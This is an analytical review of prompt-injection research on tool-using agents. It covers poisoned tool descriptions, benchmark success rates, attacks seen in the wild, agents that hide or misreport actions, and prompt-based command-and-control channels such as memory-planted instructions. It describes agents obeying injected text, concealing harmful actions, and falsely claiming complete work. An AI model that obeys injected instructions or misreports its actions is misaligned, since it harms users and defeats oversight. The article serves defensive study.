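Many applications still made this difficult in November 2025, when Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined seven MCP clients for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. The researchers also point out that people who approve many calls tend to stop reading them.

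An approval prompt that showed everything would still not show where an input came from. Shaikh and Montaruli write of Agno, a software framework for building agents that can ask for approval before a call, that "confirmation verifies the action, not its provenance." In the electricity example, the user might see the full account number and approve it anyway, because few people know their electricity company's account number.

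Some developers nevertheless rely on this check. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported that servers could change their descriptions after approval, the developers of MCP's software kit replied that hosts were expected to protect against this by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most widely used framework in the study, said its library was meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft said its documentation told developers to treat MCP servers as trusted. The developers rejected all five of the researchers' reports. Each reply reasonably describes one component's role, but if every component passes the text along, the remaining checks are the model's judgement and the user's.

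Users can also switch approval off. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security studied Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and found that another browser extension could make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This worked because the assistant didn't check whether the user had really clicked to start a task. With the "Act without asking" setting on, it read them silently. The fault lay in the software around the model, since the model received what looked like a genuine request from the user.

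### Two benchmarks on older models

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow instructions in poisoned tool descriptions. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each test, they gave a model the genuine tools from one server, one poisoned tool and a harmless request from a user. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call that used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. As in the second Cursor experiment, the poisoned tool didn't need to run.

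The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 agents (16 models, four of which were tested both with and without reasoning). Success rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3 14B with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

Attacks that changed an input to a tool call the user wanted succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that required a call the user hadn't asked for succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed purpose, and 26.7% when it didn't. Changed inputs are also the hardest for a user to notice, because the agent still calls the tool the user expects, when they expect it.

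The models almost never refused explicitly. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so most often, refused in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of failures, however, it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these calls as failures because they weren't stealthy, so the reported success rate understates how often the tool descriptions changed the models' behaviour.

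The study's main limitation is that it scored the calls the models wrote without checking what would have happened if a client had executed them. Its size is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives 1,348 test cases but the three kinds of attack it lists add up to 1,497.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) actually ran the tools and checked the agent's workspace for signs that an attack had worked, such as altered files. They tested ten models on 2,000 attack instances of 12 types, some of which combined several methods. The attacks came through tools' names, descriptions, inputs and results, and through documents that legitimate tools retrieved.

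The average success rate was 40.35%, ranging from 19.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.9% for DeepSeek V3.1. The paper's introduction gives a peak of 75.83%, which doesn't appear in its main results. The average also combines serious attacks with minor ones. The most successful type, at 76.5%, was a tool that requested information it didn't need. The paper's example is the name of the model, which most people would worry less about disclosing than about having a file deleted.

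The results for individual models are more informative. The table shows how often two types of attack succeeded against each model. One type put the instruction in a tool's description, and the other put it in a tool's result and presented it as coming from the user.

| Model | Instruction in a description | Instruction in a result, posing as the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% |
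| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in tool results that posed as the user, but it followed about half of those in tool descriptions. A model that ranks text by its role label would be expected to behave this way, because Zhang and colleagues put the descriptions in the system prompt. They didn't test this explanation.

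Injections in tool results and tool descriptions also need separate tests, because a model's good score on one is weak evidence of how it handles the other. Wang and colleagues moved another benchmark's attacks from tool results into tool descriptions, where they succeeded at most 0.1% of the time.

### Whether more capable models are more susceptible

Wang and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, concluded that more capable models were often easier to attack because they were better at following instructions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this a "Paradox of Capability" in *When the Manual Lies*. They ran 32 attacks on eight models and inspected files and server logs afterwards. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's instruction 99.7% of the time. The smaller Qwen3 32B did so only 72.3% of the time, partly because it sometimes couldn't follow instructions with several steps.

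These models usually completed the user's request as well. GPT-4o did so 99.8% of the time, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable was already mixed in 2025. The best support in MCPTox comes from Qwen3, where switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of four model sizes. But larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently more vulnerable. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%. Phi-4, a fairly small model, had a rate of 70.2%, about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

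The newest large test gives better evidence against the rule. Between 22 and 24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran their 45 scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks, for 9,720 combinations. They planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to record whether it arrived. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of combinations overall. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for the newer Sonnet 5 and 0.4% for Fable 5. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 12.4%, and Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest, at 49.7%.

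The table compares the four studies. Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 appear in most of them.

| Study | What counted as success | Range across models | Claude Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model wrote the attacker's call | 5.1% to 72.8% | 34.3% (version 3.7) | 70.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The attack changed the workspace | 19.7% to 60.9% | 52.5% (version 4) | Not tested |
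| Liu and colleagues | The sandbox held evidence of the attack | 72.3% to 99.7% | 89.3% (3.7), 89.7% (4) | 90.0% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent sent the attacker's call, read a planted file or contacted the server | 0.4% to 49.7% | 14.5% (4.5), 1.9% (5) | 3.6% |

This table supports only limited conclusions, because the choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, was at least 70% in two studies and 3.6% in a third. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether each model could complete the tasks without an attack, so some of their low rates might reflect poor tool use rather than resistance to attackers.

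That explanation is unlikely for Anthropic's newer models, which often recognised the attack. In 530 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 failed only 8 times and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. However, Sonnet 5 failed ten times, and in four of those runs it identified the prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

A model needs some ability to carry out a complicated attack, so very weak models can be safe by accident. Among capable models, training seems to determine whether they carry one out. The "paradox" probably describes a period when developers were improving their models' tool use faster than their resistance to injection.

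The low rates don't show that the newest models are safe from tool poisoning. The 45 scenarios were fixed and based on published techniques, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Opus 4.8 had a rate of only 1.5% in these scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, which is a different setting, the newer automated attacker succeeded against it nearly nine times in ten.

Some attacks also depend little on the model. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tools that websites offer to browser agents. When the attacks used misleading descriptions, average success rates were 13 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer models for three types of attack and unchanged for two others. But attacks that exploited how websites register their tools succeeded every time against the older models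 and 94% to 100% of the time against the newer ones. Those results support the permissions view, since a better model would do little to prevent these attacks.

### How much the client and framework matter

Huang and colleagues believe that the software around the model makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed, as we would expect if permissions and trust explain most of the risk. They tried four kinds of attack on each of seven clients: reading private files, recording the user's activity, creating misleading links and running a script from the internet. They judged that the client prevented the attack in 16 of the 28 tests and partly prevented it in seven. The other five attacks succeeded fully, four in Cursor and one in Cline.

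The researchers conclude that the client matters more than the model, because the same model produced different results in different clients. The evidence for this is weak. Cursor ran several models in its default setting, Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow ran an older Claude model. Three clients ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each fully prevented three attacks and partly prevented the fourth. The researchers themselves attribute several of the successful defences to the model's refusals. In the script test, they report that Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed", but that instruction may not have been an injection.

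Shaikh and Montaruli's comparison is better controlled, because they ran the same 18 models through every framework where technically possible. Nine of the 12 frameworks had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None deliberately checked descriptions for injected instructions.

The three exceptions show that the framework can still affect the rate. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that copied a trusted tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6%, mainly because it rarely completed the calls that would have sent data out. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as pieces of code instead of in the usual structured format, had the highest rate, 34.4%. The framework also mattered for some individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar frameworks.

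These results don't refute the permissions view, because every framework in the study gave the agent access to private files and a way to send data out. The study therefore couldn't measure the effect of removing either. It mostly compared frameworks that all trusted descriptions in the same way, and they failed at similar rates.

The experiment's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Of 2,113 successful attacks, 742 produced a recorded contact with the attacker's server, and 255 of those delivered the planted secret. Those 255 are fewer than 3% of all the runs that gave a result. Much of the gap between successful attacks and delivered secrets comes from the experiment's design. In about half of the successes, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. In 290 others, it read a planted file without sending anything.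 A real malicious server could have kept whatever the agent sent it, so the 3% figure understates the danger, but the 22.9% success rate includes many attacks with no confirmed theft.

### Attempts in real use

These tests all begin with the injected text already in the agent's context, so in the earlier formula for the chance of harm, the probability that an injection arrives is one. Only reports from real systems can show how often injections arrive, and those published in 2026 mostly describe attempts.

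In January, the security company Check Point warned that attackers had begun to target agents. Salivio (2026) reports in *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* that the early activity focused on extracting an agent's internal instructions, getting round its safety controls and exploiting the tools that connect it to documents and outside systems. Rojas-Carulla, the company's head of research on agent security, explains in *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* that the data came from the last quarter of 2025. They combined attacks on customers' systems protected by the company's filter, Guard, with attacks from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online game in which people try to break agents for fun or practice. This mixture is useful for learning what attackers try, but it can't show how often an ordinary company is attacked.

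Another security company, Forcepoint, looked for injected instructions on public websites and found ten in April. Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents* reports that these instructions included attempts to delete files, send $5,000 through PayPal and reveal a secret key. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* presents the same findings as confirmation that a risk thought to be theoretical had become real.

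Similar reports followed over the summer. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026), published in November, warns that hidden instructions could influence companies' agents and expose sensitive data, but does not count victims.

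Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* found that 5.91% of prompts to AI tools in business services carried a high risk of exposing sensitive data. This figure doesn't measure how many prompts contained instructions injected by attackers.

An instruction on a website proves that somebody attempted an attack, but not that it succeeded. The one Forcepoint found could cost a user $5,000 only if the user's agent visited the page, the model followed the instruction and a payment tool could send the money without effective approval. Readers also can't tell much from ten pages about how frequent such attacks are unless they know how many pages the researchers searched and how many agents visited them.

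More attacks may have succeeded than anyone has confirmed. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the log would have shown one email, sent by a trusted tool shortly after the user asked for it. A victim would have had to compare the recipient's address with their original request to discover the theft.

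## Why the agent's report can leave out or misstate what it did

The budgeting assistant's user sees one sentence, which gives their March spending as £1,840. The model generates that sentence one token at a time, like all its other output, from a context that contains the question, the calls and the results. Nothing in the loop compares the answer with the calls, so the assistant could have given the same answer if it had also emailed the transactions to a stranger.

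Asking the assistant afterwards whether it did anything else only makes it generate another answer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game. The user asks a model to secretly choose a number from one to ten and reply only that it has done so. Some questions later, the user asks for the number. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token until that last question, then picks at random, weighted by probability. Every run of the game is in the same state when the last question arrives, but different runs can produce different numbers, so the answer can't report an earlier choice.

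Unlike the secret number, an agent's calls are written in its context, so the model can look them up and report them accurately. Its explanation of why it made them is less reliable, because the model may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that successful injections divide into those the final answer reveals and those it doesn't. The difference matters to a user who could still cancel a payment or change a password. An answer can fail to tell the user the truth in at least four ways:

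| What happened | Was the truth in the model's context? | Was it in the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The injected text also asked for silence | Yes | No |
| The agent left the action out without being told to | Usually | No |
| A tool returned a false result and the agent repeated it | No | No |
| The interface hid what the model disclosed | Yes | Yes, but the user probably didn't see it |

### When the injected text asks for silence

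An attacker who can make an agent act may also be able to stop it from reporting what it did. The security company Gray Swan tested this in a public competition, with help from AI developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

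Each scenario puts the agent partway through an ordinary task and lets the attacker control one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a file. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent. When the attack works, the assistant marks a message about an important contract deadline as read, then gives the user a summary that doesn't mention it. In another, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker wants the assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted the five-star review.

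Two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. The tool judge was ordinary software that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The response had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, and some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done.

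Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. Where only the tool judge was used, an attack could succeed whatever the agent told its user, so the total of 8,648 successes is not a count of concealed attacks. The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of the rates they reported.

The prompt judge also sometimes used a loose definition of concealment. In one published example, the agent meets the definition if it runs a destructive command and presents it to the user as recommended maintenance. A user who read that answer would know that the agent ran the command but not that the command was harmful.

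Separating what the agents did from what they said makes the results more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, and so failed the tool judge's check, about 16% of the time. In about 53% of those cases, its response also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives an overall rate of 8.5%. The table shows this second percentage for Anthropic's models.

| Model | Overall attack success rate | Harmful actions where the response also satisfied the prompt judge |
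|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | About 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |

In this table, the models that resisted attacks better also hid their harmful actions less often, but Dziemian and colleagues found no consistent pattern across developers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than the older Nova 1 Premier, yet its harmful actions satisfied the prompt judge slightly more often. They conclude that resistance and concealment are at least partly independent. If so, training a model to resist injected actions won't necessarily teach it to report the ones it carries out.

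Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, not as a measure of how often attacks succeed in the real world. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker usually has to guess both. The organisers had also asked for the providers' external filters to be turned off.

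"Upper bound" is still a little too strong. The rates average over everyone's attempts, including beginners', and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A skilled attacker, or one with several turns, could do better than the average. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though its attack success rate was 0.5%.

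The models in the competition are also old. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 rarely fall for attacks collected from competitions, though known attacks are an easier test than new attacks.

### When the agent leaves it out anyway

Agents often give inaccurate reports even when there is no attacker. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn when challenged, most overstated how well the task had gone. One agent said it had fixed a database that was missing its tables, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same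 errors.

Some of these claims may have been true by luck, since "unfaithful" here includes claims that merely went beyond the evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test, which asked agents to review a set of files and say how they had scoped the review, then checked the transcript for which files they had read. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and nobody told the agents to hide anything.

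Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that they had missed files. The table shows how four of the twelve models reported their incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
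| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |

Grok 4.6 mostly didn't report how much it had reviewed, while Opus 5 always did and was wrong more often than not. Since both had the same tasks, the difference probably comes from their training or from the software each developer wraps around its model. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

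Agents sometimes report events that never happened. In a booking task described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a payment button and said it could see a message confirming the payment, but the tool's output contained no such message. The agent then added the booking to a calendar, using reservation details it had never seen.

Agents can fail to report security problems as well as their own work. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, found that this happens often. They gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder containing a planted file. The file ran extra code, harmless in this test, if the agent's program loaded it in place of a standard component. It contained no instructions to the model, so this wasn't prompt injection, and the agents had no instructions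 to keep quiet about it.

The extra code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those 62 the final report didn't mention the problem. Lack of awareness explains only some of these omissions, because in 46 of the 62 trials the agent wrote something during the task that showed it was aware of a risk, such as a note that the file had a side effect. Three of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem denied that the code had run. One of these came from GLM-5.3, in a trial where independent records showed that the code had run 19 times.

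Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, found a similar gap with prompt injection. They had an agent summarise web pages that contained injected instructions, and recorded its network traffic. The attack made the agent send out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, and 95% of those successes went undetected by safety checks that covered only the final answer. The paper's sample instruction doesn't include an order to leave the network requests out of the summary. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with the private data placed directly in its context, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. But a web page summary has no obvious place for a list of network requests, and a larger model could easily leave them out too.

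### When the tool's result is false

An agent can also report exactly what it read and still be wrong. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the server that supplies the budgeting assistant's transactions, and the server leaves out three payments to the attacker. The assistant adds up the rest correctly and gives the user a total that is too low.

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, point out that an application using the Model Context Protocol can't observe how a server produced a result, and by default treats the result as trustworthy. A false result can have the right format and plausible values, and might even be genuine data about the wrong company. They also tested servers that work properly at first and change later, so a user who checked the first few results would find nothing wrong. Their attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average, but that figure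 includes attacks that stole data, so it doesn't measure how often agents repeat false results.

An agent that receives false information from a tool may act on it or repeat it to the user. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes trading agents that received false prices and news while their tool for placing trades still worked. They made decisions about what the paper calls a "phantom portfolio". *ETDI* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a tool that is supposed to check documents for personal data sends them to an attacker and reports that it found none. The agent would repeat that result without knowing that the documents had been sent.

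A false total isn't an instruction, so a new architecture or training in whose instructions to follow would do little here. The fault lies in what the system around the model trusts. A model that checked results more closely might detect one that contradicts something else in its context, but it would have nothing to check a single believable number against.

### When the interface hides the disclosure

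Sometimes the model discloses what happened, but the user never notices. Unit 42 demonstrated this with sampling, a now-deprecated MCP feature that lets a server request text from the user's model. The researchers built a malicious server with a tool for summarising code and connected it to an unnamed coding assistant.

A user asked for a summary of a file. The server used sampling to have the model write the summary and also save a file on the user's computer, which the user hadn't requested. The model acknowledged saving the file, but the acknowledgement was buried in the summary, and Unit 42 thinks a user would be unlikely to notice it.

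In a related demonstration on the same assistant, the server got the model to write a long story after the summary, at the user's expense. The client condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so none of the story appeared in the chat, and the user would have had to open the raw output to find it. Unit 42 cautions that other clients might show the full response or warn about hidden content.

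The client's designers presumably condensed the output to make it easier to read. Cursor's simplified approval summary, which hid the stolen key in Invariant Labs' experiment, probably had the same purpose. Developers can fix this kind of false report without changing the model, for example by always listing the files a task created. But they would have to decide which details matter, because an interface that showed everything would make the important line hard to find, as the code summary did.

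### Whether "deception" is the right word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" more broadly for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. People can deceive by staying silent, but philosophers disagree about whether merely keeping someone ignorant counts as deception.

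By this definition, an attacker who asks an agent for silence is trying to deceive the user, and so is someone who runs a server that returns false totals. In the second case, the agent unknowingly passes on false information. A client that cuts off the model's disclosure also misleads the user, but this is deception only if an attacker was counting on the cutoff.

It is much harder to tell whether the model itself ever deceives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's beliefs, if it has any, are less stable than a person's and depend more on context. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as a role to play. Researchers therefore struggle to show that a model believed one thing and wrote another.

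*AI Deception* (2025) avoids this problem by defining deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition works well for a bluff in poker but less well for injected actions, because the attacker benefits from the user's ignorance, while the model that sends the signal has no obvious stake in it.

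Shkolnikov compares some misleading output to a person reading from a script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. The comparison fits an agent that follows an injected request for silence well. It doesn't completely excuse the agent, because a reader who understood the script could refuse to read it, and under Shkolnikov's definition of deceit, the aim can come from outside.

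Shkolnikov suggests checking whether a model favours a falsehood more when misleading someone brings an advantage. Researchers could adapt this to omissions by having an agent take two extra actions of similar size, one the user would object to and one they wouldn't mind, and comparing how often the final answer leaves out each. Similar rates would suggest ordinary summarising. If the agent left out the objectionable action much more often, that would be evidence of something closer to deception, though the agent might still have learned the habit from its training data.

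Without such evidence, "misleading" is the better word for omissions that nobody asked for, and it is enough for most practical purposes. Smyth and colleagues did not need to know an agent's intentions to establish that it had claimed to read a file it never opened.

### What an independent log can show

Establishing what an agent did requires a record that the agent cannot alter. In the planted-file trials, Yang, Lu and colleagues ran a monitor outside the agent's environment that recorded every file the agent created, changed or deleted. The extra code left a marker file whenever it ran, but in 10 of the 62 trials where it ran, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end. In another trial, the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been, although the code had never run. Someone who inspected only the finished folder could have missed code that ran or concluded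 that it ran when it had not.

A log's contents also depend on where in the system it is recorded. The table gives examples for a budgeting assistant that can pay bills and send email.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The application's log of tool calls | Each call and its inputs | What the tool's own code did next |
| The bank's log | Each payment, and whose login authorised it | Which text led the agent to make it |
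| A log of network traffic | Which servers the user's machine contacted | What those servers did with the data |
| A file monitor | Files that changed on the user's machine | Data that left without changing any file |

A user who compared these logs with the assistant's answer could spot an omitted email, whether or not an attacker had told the assistant to hide it. They could also find a disclosure that the interface had hidden. But the application's log wouldn't expose a false tool result, because it would contain the same false data that the assistant read. If a tampered server left out three payments, the user would have to check the bank's own log or a statement to find them. The application's log wouldn't have shown the postmark-mcp theft either, because the server's own code copied the emails.

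A log also doesn't show whether the user wanted an action, so somebody still has to compare the action with the request. Even full access to an agent's records isn't always enough to check a claim. Yang, He and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records didn't establish what state the work had been in.

Few users will read an agent's logs, which Dziemian and colleagues say are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A second model could read them instead. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work, and tested it on 419 reports. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

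Those reports covered ordinary work. In an attack, the record would include the injected text, and the model checking it would have to read that text too. The competition's organisers avoided this by removing the injected text before their prompt judge saw the transcript. A company checking its own agent wouldn't know which text to remove.

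## How an injected instruction leads to continuing contact with an attacker's server

Someone reading a log of network traffic can see that an agent contacted an unfamiliar server, but not how much control the contact gave the server's owner. Suppose the budgeting assistant can save notes and read web pages, and a stranger has put an injected instruction in a payment reference. The assistant might send the stranger the March transactions once, or save a note that makes it send the latest transactions every month. The note might instead make it check a certain web page before each task and carry out any instructions there. The stranger could then give it new instructions later by editing the page.

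Brodt and colleagues include an example of each in their review of past attacks. They call prompts that behave like malicious software "promptware".

| Degree of contact | What the attacker fixes in advance | What the attacker can change later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single transfer of data | What to take and where to send it | Nothing | EchoLeak, June 2025 |
| Repeated transfers under fixed instructions | What to take, where to send it and when | Nothing, although new data keeps arriving | ChatGPT SpAIware, September 2024 |
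| Command and control | Where the agent looks for instructions | The task itself | ChatGPT ZombAI, October 2024 |

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. The security company Aim Security found that an email from an outsider could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. The email stayed in the mailbox, so a later question might have brought it back into Copilot's context, but it would still have contained only the same instructions.

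In the SpAIware attack, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory when a user asked ChatGPT to read the page. ChatGPT loads its memories into every conversation, so it kept sending data to the attacker after the user closed the page and started a new chat. The attacker received whatever the user typed next but couldn't easily give ChatGPT a different task.

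A month later, Rehberger removed that limit in the ZombAI demonstration, in which the planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from GitHub pages that the attacker could edit. Brodt and colleagues consider this the first command-and-control channel to work entirely through prompts.

### What a continuing channel requires

According to Brodt and colleagues, command and control requires that the injected instructions persist and that the application fetch untrusted text from the internet. If the instructions don't persist, the agent stops checking for new ones. An agent that can't fetch outside text can only keep following the attacker's original instructions.

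An agent can meet both conditions without access to private data, and so without the full lethal trifecta. Both are ordinary features, and a budgeting assistant would meet them if it could remember that its user prefers pounds and look up exchange rates online.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the weaker kind, the malicious text sits in an email, document or calendar invitation and affects the agent only when a search retrieves it, so an attacker can't be sure when, or whether, that will happen. In the stronger kind, the text is in the application's own memory and enters every conversation, whatever the user asks about. The stronger kind is much more useful for command and control, because the attacker can rely on the agent to keep contacting the server.

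Only one other attack in their review reached this stage through prompts alone. In January 2026, Varonis Threat Labs demonstrated Reprompt, which began when a Microsoft Copilot user clicked a link. Copilot then kept fetching prompts from the researchers' server, so they could give it new tasks during the session. Brodt and colleagues count this as persistence, although elsewhere they define persistence as lasting across sessions. Reprompt suggests that the first condition is looser than they state, because the instructions only have to last until the agent fetches the next ones.

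### Why each new instruction is another injection

Ordinary malware is programmed to carry out its owner's commands. An agent under an attacker's control receives each command as text, usually in a tool result, and the command works only if the model treats that text as an instruction, even though neither the user nor the operator wrote it. The model already made this mistake with the original web page or email, and the attacker needs it to make the same mistake with each new command.

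Each command gives the model another chance to resist. If a model had an independent 90% chance of following each one, it would follow ten in a row only about 35% of the time. That would often stop an attacker who needed all ten steps to succeed, but it would hardly matter to one who needed only one of ten passwords.

The later mistakes may also be easier to cause than the first. If an application loads into the system prompt a saved note containing a direction to follow instructions at a certain address, those instructions then have the system prompt's authority. As with a poisoned tool description, even a model that ranked its sources perfectly might obey the attacker.

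Training a model to distrust web pages would therefore help most before the agent saves the note. After that, safety depends more on whether the application's permissions let an agent write to its own trusted instructions.

### When the agent installs ordinary malware

An injected instruction can also make an agent download and run conventional malware. Rehberger demonstrated this on Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024, under the name ZombAIs, and on Devin, an AI agent that writes software, in 2025. In both cases the malware connected to a command-and-control server and gave the attacker lasting access to the machine.

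Brodt and colleagues don't count these as command and control through prompts, because the model only gives the attacker initial access. The installed program then receives commands directly from the server, without passing them through the model. A better model could have prevented the installation, but after that, neither a better model nor deleting the agent could stop the program.

Conventional malware puts a program on the machine that security software may recognise, whereas the evidence of ZombAI was a sentence in ChatGPT's memory and a series of visits to a popular website. The user could have ended the attack by deleting the sentence, but only after noticing it.

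An attacker who can make an agent run programs has little reason to keep giving it instructions in English, because conventional malware is more predictable. Most of the attacks in the review that ran code and then set up remote control used conventional malware to do so.

### Thirty-six incidents and studies

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks into seven stages, adapted from a model that security teams use for conventional intrusions:

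1. Initial access: the injected text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text makes the model find out what the application can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive for later use.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
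7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as data or money.

Attackers can skip stages. EchoLeak, for example, involved no reconnaissance, command and control or lateral movement.

The researchers applied this scheme to 36 prominent incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages each attack included. The averages are calculated from the researchers' counts.

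| Period | Entries | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

The paper gives three different figures for attacks with four or more stages: "at least twenty-one" in its abstract, "at least fifteen" in its introduction and 22 in its table. The individual entries also add up to 22. The introduction's figure matches the number of entries from 2025 onwards.

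In the attacks Brodt and colleagues studied, the number of stages jumped after 2023 and has changed little since, although they describe a steady increase. The 2023 figure rests on only three attacks. They also chose prominent cases, so the trend may partly reflect what security researchers found interesting enough to publish. Some of the increase is probably real, because later applications had more features that attackers could use, including long-term memory and the ability to run programs.

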